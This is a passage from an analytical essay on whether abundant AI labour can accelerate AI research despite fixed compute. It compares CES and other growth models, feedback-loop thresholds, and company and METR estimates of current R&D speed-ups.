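Davidson cites the 6.25 figure as sixfold. It compares two imaginary companies, neither of which has a normal mix of staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from a real company's staff to one made up entirely of its best people would multiply the pace by only about 2.5. That is below the maximum of 5 that an elasticity of 0.7 allows, so the survey conflicts with the factory estimates less than the sixfold figure suggests. The respondents were also friends of the two forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute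 a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments, which is more interesting because this kind of ability could raise the ceiling.

If the formula is right and λ is 1, answers about compute can determine both α and ρ. The safety researchers' two answers imply a ρ of about −0.57 and an α of 0.12. The elasticity is then 0.64, close to the factory estimates, but the maximum speed is 38 because their work depends so little on compute.

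Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that with a tenth of the compute, frontier researchers would work at 0.4 times their present pace, not 0.6. On that guess, the maximum speed from unlimited labour is 14 times the present pace if ten times the compute would make the same researchers 1.5 times as fast, and 52 times if it would make them 1.8 times as fast. Both 1.5 and 1.8 are compatible with the Twitter poll, and few people could judge their own productivity precisely enough to choose between them.

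The interviews with five employees provide the most relevant evidence. They were asked how fast AI progress would be with a workforce that did 900 times as much work as today's, if compute kept growing as usual. Their answers ranged from roughly 2 to 20 times the present pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. If software accounts for half of recent progress, a fivefold overall speed-up requires software to improve about ten times as fast. The CES formula with α = 0.5 gives a tenfold speed-up for that amount of labour when ρ is −0.2.

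By the same conversion, the five people's answers range from about 4 to 40 times for software. That range is wider than the one in dispute between Epoch AI and Davidson, where the formula gives 4.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 30 at ρ = 0. The answers also depended on the wording. When interviewers asked about each source of improvement separately, the estimates multiplied to a geometric mean of 14, nearly three times the direct answer.

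### Whether a low ceiling is implausible in itself

Davidson rejects low ceilings mainly because he can list many ways abundant labour would get more out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland give numerical estimates for a similar list, assuming an AI system that matches the best human programmers, works 30 times as fast and runs as many copies, while humans still choose the experiments.

| Use of abundant programming labour | Estimated effect on pace |
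|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Preventing bugs, stopping early and using chips more fully | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots, because all the programmers are copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

In the first row, a team that received all of a company's chips instead of a fifth of them would work only about 1.5 times as fast today, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could work up to five times as fast.

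Multiplying these estimates gives a speed-up of 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland then extend the list to AI systems that also match the best researchers at choosing experiments. The product is then 417, which they consider too high, and they settle on 25 after looking at the surveys. Multiplying the items is risky because they overlap. For example, stopping experiments early saves less compute if researchers have already made them small and avoided the bad ones.

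Some of the items also have natural limits. Suppose bugs and overlong experiments waste 40 per cent of research compute, and chips do useful calculations only 40 per cent of the time. Eliminating the waste would speed up research at most 1.7-fold, and perfect code would multiply that by at most 2.5, for a total of about 4. To reach a maximum speed of 30, smaller and better-designed experiments would have to contribute another factor of seven. The argument for a high maximum therefore depends mostly on such experiments, and it is still unclear how reliably small experiments predict the results of large ones.

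A sceptic can accept a low ceiling, which Davidson calls a viable position worth exploring. One commenter argued along these lines that the most valuable experiments are full-scale, and that AI companies already run their chips day and night. If programmers' time were the bottleneck, companies could hire more mid-level engineers until it no longer was. AI engineers would also need chips that could otherwise run experiments. But busy chips may be running badly chosen experiments, and companies can't hire unlimited numbers of researchers as good as their best.

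Because doubling both inputs doubles research effort, a maximum speed of M times today's means that perfect researchers in unlimited numbers could match today's pace of progress with 1/M of today's research compute. A maximum of 2 implies that they would still need half of today's compute, while a maximum of 30 implies that they would need only about 3 per cent. The first claim seems too pessimistic to me if companies waste much of their compute. Whether the second is plausible depends on how small useful experiments can be.

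If a direct judgement of the maximum speed determines ρ, the CES formula is no longer evidence for that maximum and only estimates the speeds below it.

Davidson also mentions a thought experiment, which he tentatively credits to Greenblatt, in which infinitely many artificial researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no separate compute for experiments. In principle, then, labour could replace compute completely, so the ceiling can't be exact. But replacing a single modern chip would take about 10^16 workers calculating at the speed of Greenblatt's abacus.

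### Formulas without a symmetric ceiling

Greenblatt suggested that a low limit on the benefits of labour might be easier to defend if compute had no such limit. A simple version, with today's inputs again set to 1, is:

pace = K^0.5 · min(L^0.5, 10)

More chips always increase the pace, but more labour can never multiply it by more than 10. This avoids the absurd conclusion about the abacus and fits the history of compute, which grew enormously and stayed useful. But once labour has grown a hundredfold, adding researchers does nothing, even if the number of chips has grown just as much. Greenblatt found this somewhat crazy. Davidson found it less strange, because small experiments may eventually become too small relative to the largest training runs to be informative, and researchers may run out of ways to design them better.

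Another possibility is that experiments have to follow one another. If each depends on the result of the last and takes a week, a project with 20 such steps takes 20 weeks, however many researchers and chips the company has. Davidson sketched a formula for this case, which becomes the following after a small correction so that no research means no progress:

pace ∝ log(1 + √(L · E)/1,000)

E is the number of experiments the company can run. If √(L · E) is 1,000 today, multiplying both inputs by a thousand makes progress 10 times as fast, and multiplying them by a million makes it only 20 times as fast. Greenblatt's argument from the growth of compute doesn't apply here, because compute isn't the bottleneck. Davidson doubts the formula because it implies that expanding research eventually becomes almost pointless, which he says has never happened in another science. He also had to choose the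 constant so that returns fall off just above the present level.

The constant-compute model on LessWrong drops the CES formula and concentrates on feedback from past discoveries. In the notation used here, it is roughly:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (A^γ · K)^a · (A^δ · L)^b

The exponents a and b are the weights on compute and labour, and γ and δ describe how much better software increases the effectiveness of each. With K and L fixed, progress accelerates if φ + aγ + bδ is above 1. If a = b = 0.5, γ = 1 and φ = −0.2 (the post cites evidence that φ is negative in other fields), this requires each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to make AI labour more than 2.6 times as effective. The post describes that effect on labour as probably the most important unknown and says nobody can measure it yet. But the model multiplies powers of its inputs, as Cobb-Douglas does, so it assumes there is no ceiling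 and can't be used to find out whether one exists.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also uses Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute. Its limit is on the labour side instead, because AI never automates every research task and one task can't replace another. If AI does 99 per cent of the tasks almost instantly, labour becomes at most 100 times as productive. METR's researcher built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours and expects that some of the assumptions may change.

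### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, treats programming and judgement separately. In its current model, which it introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the CES formula covers only the work of carrying out experiments:

X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the rate at which a company completes experiments, and L is programming labour. The exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 mean that both inputs have diminishing returns even before the company combines them. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which is within Davidson's preferred range. With α = 0.5, unlimited programming labour would raise X almost 90-fold. The group is very unsure of this limit, and its 90 per cent interval for the pace of research with unlimited programming labour runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace.

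The model then multiplies X by research taste, T, which is the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · T · X

Eventually more programming hardly raises X, because compute limits experiments. But taste can keep improving as AI becomes more capable. If T doubles m times whenever A doubles, progress accelerates when φ + m is above 1. In the ordinary CES model with σ below 1, acceleration requires φ alone to be above 1. Fixed compute therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in the model with taste, even though compute and programming are complements. With Lifland's parameter values, the chance that better taste alone is enough is 38 per cent.

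Lifland also adjusts the results for possibilities that the model omits. One is that companies with abundant AI labour would move to research that needs less compute. Partly for this reason, he puts the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of fully automated programming at 60 per cent, up from the model's 43 per cent.

The evidence on taste comes from human researchers, so applying it beyond the human range also requires extrapolation. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand, who is about three standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median taste. If taste kept growing at that rate, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste. Twelve survey responses suggest that the rate is roughly constant among humans, and the model slows the growth as taste approaches an upper limit. Nobody has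 observed a researcher far enough above the human range to check either assumption.

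## Measuring how strongly AI now speeds AI research

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring how much AI speeds up AI research today, and repeating the measurement as AI improves, so that forecasters don't have to extrapolate one value of σ to a millionfold increase in labour. They doubt that anyone knows the formula by which researchers, AI systems and experiments combine, because it depends on how useful extra intelligence is. But we only need the formula's slope at the present point to find out whether AI is causing progress to accelerate now.

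### The strength of the loop

Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' condition, with symbols adapted to the ones used here, is:

r · e_R · e_C > 1

Here r is the return to research, as before, e_C is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and e_R is the effect of capability on research effort. The earlier condition, r · ε > 1, is the special case in which doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour.

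If the product is above 1, the acceleration is *self-sustaining*, meaning that progress speeds up even if the company adds no chips or staff. The condition can hold today and fail later because the elasticities change.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past models that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If r is 1, the value that matches past growth, the loop sustains itself when one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were one point apart.

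The threshold comes from one year of normal progress, in which algorithmic efficiency triples, adding about 7 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort roughly triples too, which replaces the growth that companies used to get by hiring people and buying chips. At 9 per cent a point, effort grows only 1.9-fold, so progress would slow down without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by 9 per cent for each point that models have gained. In a survey by Anthropic, engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded.

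The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and note that labour is only one part of research. If labour has a weight of one half in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is about 4 per cent per point of capability. The numbers also come from different models, since the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But an average since early 2025 could understate the present effect, because a point of capability now seems to help research more than it used to.

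The threshold is also uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. The table shows the threshold at different rates of efficiency growth, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
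| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough but 4 per cent would not. The threshold is too low if either of two other assumptions is wrong. First, the calculation leaves out recent growth in the compute used to run AI researchers. If that growth has made research effort rise more than threefold a year, r is below 1. Second, the calculation assumes that algorithms work equally well at every scale. If half of the capability gain from better algorithms appeared only in larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would need about 31 per cent a point.

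Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate e_R from company budgets. They treat AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a power of capability. Older studies suggest that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If companies minimise their costs, e_R is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to be at least half at the higher estimate and the whole budget at the lower one. Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI researchers compared with what they spend on staff and experiments.

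The elasticity σ still matters in this approach because it determines how quickly e_R falls as AI labour becomes abundant. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, for example, the gain from one per cent more labour falls from 0.50 to 0.28 per cent after a tenfold increase in labour, whereas under Cobb-Douglas it stays at 0.50 per cent. Repeated measurements of e_R could therefore reveal a compute limit long before research approaches its maximum speed.

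However, each new model may also add more labour per ECI point than the last, which would hide the decline. A rising e_R shows that the loop is getting stronger, but not that it will keep strengthening once experiments are scarce.

### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli splits the loop in two. *Capability* in his model is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the workforce of AI researchers doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

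efficiency return = g_E / g_R

capability return = g_H / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_H is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only humans can do.

For g_R, Tadepalli uses the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. His efficiency growth rate is a weighted average of four very different figures. Half the weight goes to a study of how cheaply models can reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which found a 3.2-fold improvement each year. The lowest figure, about 1.1-fold, counts only algorithms that work equally well at any scale.

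Measuring capability is harder because nobody has published a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The capability return is then 3.45.

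The 60 per cent figure depends on how common very long tasks are, and the estimate comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability return to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then draws the inputs at random 200,000 times from the ranges he considers supported by evidence. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The ranking of the two returns is more robust, since efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws.

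Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning σ would remove only 2 per cent, because σ appears only in the capability condition, which usually holds anyway. Even at σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace each other, the capability return would be 1.35 with the other inputs at their central values.

The compute objection could still be important. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, taken from Epoch AI's GATE model, describes substitution between research tasks. His model includes compute only for running AI researchers, so it can't be used to estimate how well those researchers could replace experiments.

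By his own figures, if research effort includes experiments, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, which lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Even under Cobb-Douglas, the return falls to about 0.27 if the number of chips is then fixed, experiments have a weight of two thirds, and better software doesn't reduce the compute they need. Ho and Whitfill applied the same correction to their estimates of r.

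### What the companies report

AI companies now publish figures on how much research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much it delegates. According to Tadepalli, the index divides Anthropic's model research into 378 categories, weights them by the staff time they take, and rates how far AI has automated each one. By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. The company rated the categories with its own models and published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

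OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed successfully, according to OpenAI figures that Help Net Security reported in September.

These figures measure who does the work, not how fast the technology improves. Anthropic has defined an early-warning threshold for the speed of progress, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by mid-July.

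METR published that review in November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The table combines figures from three accounts of the study: Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and two commentaries, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

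| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
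| METR, including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

METR's estimate of 1.9 uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Infobae, METR warns that this index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up easily checked work such as programming and mathematics first, so a doubling on this index would not necessarily mean a doubling in other work.

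METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute used to account for half of the progress and kept growing at its old rate, the rate of software progress must have roughly tripled for the overall rate to double. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it considers this number very uncertain.

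But Anthropic may have accelerated the growth of its research compute without accelerating that of its training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. If AI makes labour more productive and the company increases compute in the same proportion, labour contributes only 55 per cent of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by this share attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

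His argument matters because the compute objection assumes a fixed number of chips, but Anthropic's compute spending rose nearly fivefold in the year to mid-2026. A doubling of progress under those conditions shows that AI and growing compute together can speed up research, but not how much AI could speed it up without more compute.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Thezvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't judge for themselves. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in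 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

### Three explanations for the same speed-up

Anthropic's staff report a much larger gain than the benchmarks show. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

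Suppose nevertheless that 12 is roughly right for the tasks on which AI helps, that software progress has tripled, and that research compute has grown no faster than before. At least three explanations fit these numbers. The table assumes α = 0.5.

| What limits progress | Gain in labour | ρ | Resulting pace | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | 12-fold, as staff report | −0.2 | 3.0 | 32 |
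| People | 12-fold on most work, but no gain on 3 per cent of it | 0 | 3.0 | None from compute |
| Weak AI labour | 9-fold, because staff overestimate | 0 | 3.0 | None from compute |

In the second row, people still do 3 per cent of the original work at their old speed, which limits the overall gain in labour to ninefold. In the third row, AI helps with all the work, but less than staff believe. An error of one third in an informal poll is therefore enough to hide whether the maximum speed is 32 or there is no maximum. If research compute did grow faster than before, labour contributed less than the table assumes, and whatever limits its contribution must be stronger.

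The same problem affects data on code. Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a July analysis, METR (2026) showed that very different speedups in coding could produce this increase. If the elasticity between code and other work is below about 0.5, AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, but engineers gained so little from extra code that they spent the saved time on other work. If the elasticity is higher, AI might have made coding only moderately faster, but extra code was valuable enough for engineers to write much more of it.

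### Experiments that could separate them

A company could distinguish the explanations by changing one input at a time. If experiments are the bottleneck, teams should gain a lot from more chips and little from more people or more copies of the AI. If people are the bottleneck, more people should help far more than more copies of the AI. If AI labour is weak, removing the AI should slow teams much less than they expect.

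Varying AI help and compute together would be even more informative. A company could randomly assign research projects to four groups, with or without AI and with normal or quadrupled compute. The table shows the predicted benefit of the extra compute if AI multiplies labour by 12 and α is 0.5 for a team without AI.

| ρ | Speed-up from four times the compute, without AI | Speed-up from four times the compute, with AI |
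|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, extra compute helps teams with and without AI equally. If labour and compute are complements, it helps the team with AI more, because that team has more ideas waiting to be tested. At ρ = −0.4, the speed-up from extra compute is 40 per cent larger with AI than without. This would be much easier to detect than the difference of about 2 per cent that the same ρ makes when a company doubles its researchers.

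Researchers have run trials of AI help, though not of compute. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and used a coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each of 246 real programming tasks. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI made these developers less productive. METR tried to repeat the study later that year with 57 developers, but the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and reported their time unreliably. An AI company could avoid the selection problem by settling the list of projects before deciding which ones get AI. It would still need a better measure of research progress than its staff's own reports.

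Such a trial also has limits that better design can't remove. Teams in the same company learn from each other, so a discovery by one group would help the others and make the groups look more alike. Every team would also share the company's single largest training run. A trial could show that small experiments are enough for today's models, but not whether teams would need larger ones for more advanced models. And a twelvefold increase in labour is far smaller than the thousandfold or millionfold increases in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

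### Data that companies could publish

Companies would be able to share their budgets more easily than the results of their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research.

Changes in these spending shares would help identify the bottleneck. As AI labour gets cheaper, the share spent on experiments should rise if experiments are hard to replace, and the share spent on human researchers should rise if people are hard to replace. If AI labour is a good substitute for both, its share should rise and theirs should fall. These patterns would be less clear at a company that can't buy as many chips as it wants.

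OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in the share of research compute that runs its coding models, but didn't give the share. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less and could now be anything up to 100 per cent. The budget version of Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires at least half of all research spending to go to AI labour, so the current share would show whether OpenAI is near that threshold.

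They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which outsiders can only guess. These figures would improve estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Tadepalli's largest source of uncertainty is how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Companies could measure that by recording how much inference compute each new model needs to complete the same set of research tasks.

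Finally, Cunningham and colleagues want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. Counting advances would be a better guide than counting lines of code if the company also recorded how much each advance improved its models and how much compute went into finding it. With those records, outsiders could check whether AI is finding improvements that take fewer experiments to find, or only proposing more ideas to test on the same chips.
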